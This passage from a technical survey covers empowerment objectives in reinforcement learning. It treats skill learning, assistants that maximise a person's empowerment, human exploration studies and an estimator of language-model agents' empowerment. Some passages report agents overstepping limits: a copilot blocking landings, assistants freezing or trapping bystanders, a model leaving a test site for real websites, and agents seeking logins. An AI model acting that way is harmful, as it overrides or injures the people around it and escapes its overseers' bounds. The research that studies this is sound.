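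Fixing the distribution loses little empowerment if there are plenty of codes, because several codes can share one behaviour. The lever that sticks half the time reaches its capacity when the agent pulls it 40% of the time. An agent with ten equally likely codes can do this by pulling the lever for only four of them. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that a uniform distribution loses no empowerment when the codes are continuous. One comparison method in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) is a compromise in which a network learns how often to use each skill but is penalised for uneven use.

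### Goal-reaching as a special case

In all three methods, the agent decides what each code means. Code 7 may mean "run north" in one training run and "lie on your back" in the next. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the code is a goal that somebody specifies, such as a position, and the agent earns a reward for reaching it. Jongwook Choi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this method is a case of variational empowerment, a result that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite in comparing such objectives.

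The derivation takes only a few lines. Let the code be a desired state g, drawn from a fixed distribution. Instead of training a decoder, fix it as a bell curve around the state s′ that the agent reaches, with width σ. In natural logarithms, the lower bound becomes

H(G) + average of ln q(g | s′) = constant − average of ‖g − s′‖² / (2σ²)

The entropy of the goals, H(G), doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can raise the bound only by ending up closer to its goal. This closeness is an ordinary goal-reaching reward, so an algorithm that maximises it also maximises a lower bound on empowerment.

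In this case, the distribution over codes is a goal prior, and the decoder determines how success is scored. If a robot arm is placing a cup and σ is 1 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically, being 1 cm off to the side lowers the reward as much as being 10 cm too high. A decoder that ignores the vertical direction would remove height from the goals. A designer who fixes both the codes and the decoder has therefore chosen the goals and how to score them, even though the formula is still a bound on mutual information.

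The choice of decoder matters more here than the choice of distribution. DIAYN fixes the distribution over its codes, but this doesn't commit it to particular goals because the codes have no meaning in advance. If two of its skills swap codes, the decoder can learn the new labels and the information stays the same. With a fixed decoder, the same swap makes the agent miss both goals. A learned decoder lets the agent train without specified goals, but the skills it learns may not be ones that anybody wants.

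### Skills that differ without going anywhere

A common complaint is that skills learned through mutual information often reach only a narrow range of states. Suppose a robot with precise joint sensors has 16 skills. It could run to 16 parts of a hall, or it could stand still and bend one knee to 16 slightly different angles. If the decoder can identify every skill, both sets earn the maximum reward of 4 bits, so a robot that has learned to bend its knee gains no more reward by learning to cross the hall.

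Seohong Park and colleagues responded to this problem in 2024 with METRA. It trains a map φ from states to points in space, in which states one time step apart can be at most a distance of 1 apart. The agent earns

z · (φ(s′) − φ(s))

at each step, where z is a direction that serves as the code. These rewards add up to the distance covered in the direction z, so a skill that travels for 50 steps can earn up to 50, while one that moves back and forth earns almost nothing.

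This also changes the result in the booth with the dial. The agent can set the dial to any position in one step, so all positions are at most one step apart and turning the dial can never earn the agent much. If the dial had 800 positions and moved only one click per step, turning it could earn as much as moving along a long corridor. METRA measures differences in travel time, which is often sensible for a robot that needs to get around, but less so for an alarm button that has a large effect after a single press.

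*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that METRA still relies on mutual information. It groups METRA with methods that maximise the information between a skill and the transitions it produces, a quantity that METRA's objective for the map φ approximates to second order. On this view, the skills spread out because the decoder's restricted form lets it distinguish them only by their direction in the learned space. In the paper's experiments, a more flexible decoder made both training and behaviour worse because it learned to recognise tiny differences.

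Coarser sensors are another remedy. If the decoder can only distinguish positions a metre apart, the robot has to travel several metres to make its 16 skills recognisable. After that, it again has no incentive to travel farther. Both remedies keep the formula for mutual information but change which differences count, so the designer's choice of decoder or sensor partly determines what the robot learns, as a reward would.

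*The Geometry of Empowerment* makes a more general version of the complaint. For worlds with finitely many states, Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment guarantees a minimum level of later success. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and the variance they specify, the best skill earns on average at least about half the mutual information in nats. Continuous worlds have no such guarantee, because an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills that all end very close together. If rewards change smoothly with position, these skills all earn nearly the same, however high the empowerment.

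### Looking for places with many skills

Skill-learning methods usually start the agent from roughly the same state each time and train it to use its influence there, not to find states where it would have more. Gregor and colleagues had already described the further aim of reaching the state with the most options. *Scaling Empowered Agents* now pursues this aim in large simulated worlds, using two policies. One learns skills, and its decoder's success from a given state is used to estimate that state's empowerment. The other is rewarded with this estimate and learns to go to states where it is high. In each training episode, the agent first moves to a promising state and then tries a skill there.

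The largest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft. The agent has 17 actions and receives 1,345 numbers describing what it perceives. After a billion steps without any reward from the game, it regularly completed 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements. The best earlier method for exploring without such rewards completed about 5.5 after the same amount of training. The agent gathered materials, made tools and fought off zombies. Early in training, it also built a shelter out of crafting tables and plants. An agent rewarded only for staying alive never learned the more complex crafting.

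This is the strongest evidence so far that seeking empowerment can lead to useful behaviour in a large world. But Ji and colleagues counted only changes in the agent's inventory as outcomes. They excluded health, hunger and thirst because an agent that seeks control over its health might learn skills that lower it. Most of the 22 achievements involve collecting, making or placing items, all of which change the inventory. This choice of outcome therefore steered the agent towards many of the achievements, although the agent was not given the game's scores.

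Their experiments with the same simulated four-legged robot in the same arena show the effect of the outcome variable even more clearly. When the outcome included all 42 variables, among them the joint angles and the position of a ball, the robot walked to the centre of the arena and used its skills to move off in different directions. When the outcome was only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. Robots trained with the comparison methods, including Mohamed and Rezende's from 2015, barely moved in the first case and didn't reliably approach the ball in the second.

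The experimenters also couldn't judge whether training had worked from the information values alone. With all 42 variables, an agent trained with one version of the method scored highly by making tiny movements that the decoder could recognise. They therefore also checked external measures, such as the distance to the ball and the number of achievements. These measures reflect a judgement about what good behaviour is, even though the agent is never rewarded for them.

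Training several such agents together is a further problem, which Tiomkin and colleagues left to future research in 2023. Shah and colleagues' method treats the other agents' actions as noise, but this noise can remove an agent's empowerment entirely. In the example of the staircase lamp with two switches, one person makes their actions most informative by flipping their switch at random, which leaves the other person with no empowerment over the lamp. If two agents each try to make their own actions informative, both can therefore end up with no empowerment.

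### Goals in states with little empowerment

Salge and colleagues warn about goals, such as parking in a corner, that put an agent in a state with little empowerment. Their warning applies to every agent in this section that seeks empowered states.

One response is to direct empowerment towards a goal. Gregor and colleagues suggest combining their objective with an external reward, so that the agent mainly learns options that earn high reward. Leibfried and colleagues use a weighted sum of reward and empowerment, so the agent's behaviour depends on the weights. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it spends parked in a corner, and w points per bit of one-step empowerment. Open floor offers 0.74 bits more than the corner, so in the long run parking scores higher only if w is below about 1.36. Leibfried and colleagues propose changing the weights during training, which could let empowerment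 guide the agent early on and the task reward guide it later.

Mohamed and Rezende mention another option that they did not test, which is to reward the agent for changes in empowerment instead of its level. With a discount rate γ, the bonus for moving from s to s′ would be

γ E(s′) − E(s)

The robot then gains points when it moves to open floor and loses points when it returns to the corner. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to −E(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the robot does. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best. The robot would therefore still learn to park, and empowerment could affect only how quickly it learns.

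## Studies of assistants, people and language-model agents

Designers can also reward an agent for someone else's empowerment. The main appeal is that an assistant trained this way doesn't have to guess what the person wants. To test whether this helps, researchers have given real or simulated people a specific task, paired them with such an assistant, and counted how often they succeeded.

### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

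In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) placed a simulated person in a grid world, surrounded by blocks too heavy for the person to move. The person walked greedily towards a goal cell. A robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by running 1,000 random trials and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. For comparison, another robot watched the person's moves and tried to infer the goal from a list of candidates.

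| Robot's method | Success, person starts in a corner | Success, person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal listed | 100% | 100% |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 55% |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the robot mistakenly pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stopped next to the block, which gave the robot no further clues, so both stayed where they were. The empowerment robot avoided this failure but was slower. Starting from the centre, the person needed 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal with its help, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inference robot when that robot had two candidate goals, one of them correct. The set-up also suited empowerment, because a trapped person needs a way out whatever the goal is.

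Du and colleagues then tested people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. A copilot program could override the player's commands. It didn't see the site, but its reward during training depended on landing there. One version also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment. Twenty participants played 50 rounds with each version, without knowing how they differed. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained with the bonus. Because both copilots were rewarded for landing, the study shows what empowerment can add to a task reward but doesn't test empowerment alone. When the experimenters gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing.

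The participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

Calculating empowerment during play would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues based the bonus on a stand-in, the variance of the lander's final position over ten random continuations. Variance can fall while information rises. If a craft can reach only two spots, 10 metres to the left and 10 metres to the right, the variance is 100 and the information is 1 bit. If it can reach all 21 spots at one-metre intervals between them, the variance drops to 37 but the information rises to 4.39 bits. Gusts of wind would raise the variance without giving the player any control. Du and colleagues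 acknowledge that their stand-in assumes equal noise everywhere.

Choosing position as the outcome variable already reflected the task, since the player's goal was a place to land. But position didn't cover everything that mattered to the player. Swapping the keys for the left and right thrusters would leave both the variance and the capacity unchanged, as in the relabelling result of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, but a player used to the old keys would crash more often.

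### Learning from what the person does

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) repeated the grid experiment with more blocks. The earlier method did well with two blocks, but with more it did worse than a robot that moved at random.

Their own method uses effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual choices convey about a state at a random later time. Two scores supply the estimate. One rates how well a future state fits the current state and both agents' actions, and the other leaves out the person's action. Networks learn both scores by picking the true future out of a batch that also contains futures from other moments. Apart from a constant, the difference between the scores estimates

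log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

where s⁺ is the future state and a is the person's action. The assistant receives this difference as its reward. It also learns to plan ahead for it, and a version that looked only at the next step did much worse.

The harder test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant worked with a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

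| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Reward inference barely differed from random in two kitchens and was far worse in the third, so the results are little evidence of how empowerment compares with an assistant that infers goals well. In one kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It did this because it gave the cook's action more effect.

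The method depends on the cook's goals more than you would expect from its reward formula. A person's choices carry information only if they vary, and they vary partly because people want different things at different times. The mix of goals in the training data therefore influences what the assistant learns to protect. If the cooks in the data only made onion soup, an assistant would have no reason to keep the tomatoes within reach. Myers and colleagues consider this focus on the states people actually seek an advantage over the 2005 definition, which counts every state a person could reach.

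### A guarantee that needs a prior

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and reward. For a discount rate γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) J

where E is the discounted effective empowerment in nats, and J is the person's expected reward, averaged over reward functions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number β measures how consistently the person picks better actions, and e is about 2.718. Raising E therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for J.

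The argument has two steps. First, where a person ends up in the distant future depends on their goal and hardly at all on their present move. The move therefore predicts the distant future only to the extent that it reveals the person's reward function, so the quantity is related to goal revelation. Second, the reward at stake limits how much the move can reveal. A person whose options all promise the same reward is equally likely to choose any of them and reveals nothing, so a choice can reveal something only when some options promise more reward than others.

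The guaranteed minimum for the average reward can be small. If E is 0.25 and β is 10, the minimum is 0.14. For a person with a β of 20 and the same E, it is only 0.07, because a more consistent person reveals as much when less reward is at stake.

The proof also assumes that the person can eventually reach every state, and it needs a goal prior in which every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Myers and colleagues say that other priors can work, but that the objective would then generally need a correction term favouring the states that are more likely to carry reward. A designer who knows that people care more about some states would therefore have to put that knowledge into the objective to keep the guarantee.

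Even then, the guarantee holds on average over goals, so an individual can still end up worse off. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to try to prevent the birth.

### Leaving decisions to the programmer

Programming assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to stop earlier. They reasoned that writing predictable text gives a person little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that text and leave the unpredictable parts to the person.

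To build the training data, the researchers cut each program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how probable the rest was. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 50%, the first three have a combined probability of 81%. Adding the fourth would lower it to 41%, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three.

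The information that a person's next words carry about the future can't exceed the entropy of those words, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment. But unpredictable text can also have low effective empowerment. For example, the name a programmer gives a variable may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does, and the assistant still stops there, as it would before a choice of algorithm. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate a rough approximation.

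In the first evaluation of the assistants, language models played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test. The baselines were the same assistants without training, with or without a length limit, and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: new method | Gemma: best rival | Llama 70B as programmer: new method | Llama 70B: best rival |
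|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method did better in all six comparisons, though the smallest gap is within sampling error. All six were with other assistants, so they don't show how well the simulated programmers would have done alone.

In a study with 18 human programmers, 78% preferred the new assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the new one. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved more problems. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and these were about half as long. Participants may just have liked being interrupted less.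 Testing this would require a comparison with an equally brief assistant.

The model that judged predictability was not given the problem the programmer was solving. But the programs used for training were all attempts at competition problems, and the tests used the same kind of task, so the assistants had learned what is predictable for someone with that kind of goal. Code that is routine in a competition may require a deliberate choice in other software, such as a hospital's records system.

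### The bystander

An assistant that empowers one person can reduce another's empowerment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal cell, and a new goal then appeared elsewhere. The table shows the share of 100 generated grids in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

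| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box because doing so would not have helped the user.

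The share of grids in which the empowerment assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment ranges from 27% to 56%. Yang and colleagues count any drop, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were as likely to be good as bad would lower the bystander's empowerment in about half of the grids. These results show that the assistant can harm bystanders, but not that it usually does.

To explain the 96%, Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do so, because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random anyway. That assumption seems to have protected the bystander here, though the objective didn't include the bystander's interests.

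One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Weighting both people equally is also a choice, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to put first.

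The outcome variable in all these grids was the person's position three steps later. This suits the goals, which were cells to reach, but it would not capture a bystander's loss of access to a tool or a document if the bystander could still walk anywhere.

### What players explore

Researchers have also used games to study whether people seek empowerment when nobody rewards them for it. In *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements, including water and fire, and combine them to create as many as 720 other objects. An object is empowering if it can be used to create many others.

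Players chose combinations they expected to work, which is the simplest rival explanation, but they also favoured objects that would allow further combinations. This second preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, where players couldn't use their knowledge of the world to guess what would lead to what. Players therefore seem to have relied on their own beliefs about what each object could do, which is closer to subjective than to objective empowerment.

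In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared adults, children and AI agents in the survival game Crafter. They tested empowerment against two alternatives: the variety of states a player visits, and how much the player learns about how the world works. Variety and empowerment both correlated with progress in the game, and learning did so less consistently. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The correlation doesn't show that players were aiming for empowerment, because players who make progress in Crafter acquire tools, which let them do more.

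In Little Alchemy 2, the outcome variable also fits the goal of the game, which is to make new objects. A preference for objects that lead to more objects is therefore hard to distinguish from a sensible plan for playing well. A game in which the empowering choice led away from the objective would distinguish the two.

### Scoring language-model agents from their logs

Tests of language-model agents usually consist of tasks that people have written and know how to grade, which takes a lot of work. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose estimating effective empowerment from records of what the agents did and saw, without using the grades. Their estimator works as follows:

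1. Collect triples from the records, each with an observation, the agent's action and a later observation from the same run.
2. Convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a pretrained language model, and compress the list with a small network.
3. Train two scores on the embeddings, one with the action and one without, in the same way as Myers and colleagues.
4. Average the difference between the scores over all the triples.

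The embedding is needed because different texts can describe the same situation. A program that counts distinct texts would treat "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two outcomes. Song and colleagues tested the method on a grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could also calculate effective empowerment by counting the true states. When another model reworded every observation, typical errors were 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting texts, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for the embedding method.

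In these two games, agents with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, averaged over randomly chosen goals. When the experimenters removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Adding boxes or disks lowered effective empowerment relative to potential empowerment, the channel capacity, which the experimenters calculated with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The gap between the two is a natural measure of skill because it shows how much of the available influence an agent fails to use.

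The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. They report rank correlations between empowerment and reward of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, and no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse. The single-site figures can't come from ranking the four models once each, because a rank correlation across four items without ties can only be a multiple of 0.2. Song and colleagues may have counted repeated training runs of the estimator separately.

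The agreement also depends on how one defines success. Song and colleagues used a discounted reward, which is higher for agents that finish quickly. These are the results for three OpenAI models, now well behind the best available, on the imitation of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
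| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o had the highest reward and empowerment. But o3 completed the most tasks and had the lowest empowerment of the three, so the last column would mislead someone who cared only about task completion. The fourth model, Qwen, did poorly on this site but had similar empowerment to o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In 41% of its runs, it left the imitation site for real websites, where its actions led to many different pages unrelated to its task.

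Song and colleagues also suggest using the measure to detect when agents gain power. They changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True values can't be negative, so the second figure gives an idea of the estimator's error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. This is promising for monitoring because nobody had labelled logging in as important for the estimator.

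The estimator never receives the goals or the grades, but the goals still affect its result. Song and colleagues gave the agents tasks to vary their behaviour, and had a language model write more tasks to obtain enough data. With other tasks, the agents would have made different choices and visited different pages, and their effective empowerment could have differed. The link to reward also relies on the theorem of Myers and colleagues, with the same uniform prior over reward functions.

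Outcome differences that don't matter to the task can raise measured empowerment, as happened in a test on simulated customer service. Three sizes of one Qwen model helped customers by calling software tools. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On retail tasks, where all three failed at least 93% of the time, empowerment fell with model size. The smaller models made up invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. Their actions determined which message came back, so the estimator counted this as influence. Giving all error messages the same embedding might remove the reversal, but someone would first have to decide that the differences between them don't matter.
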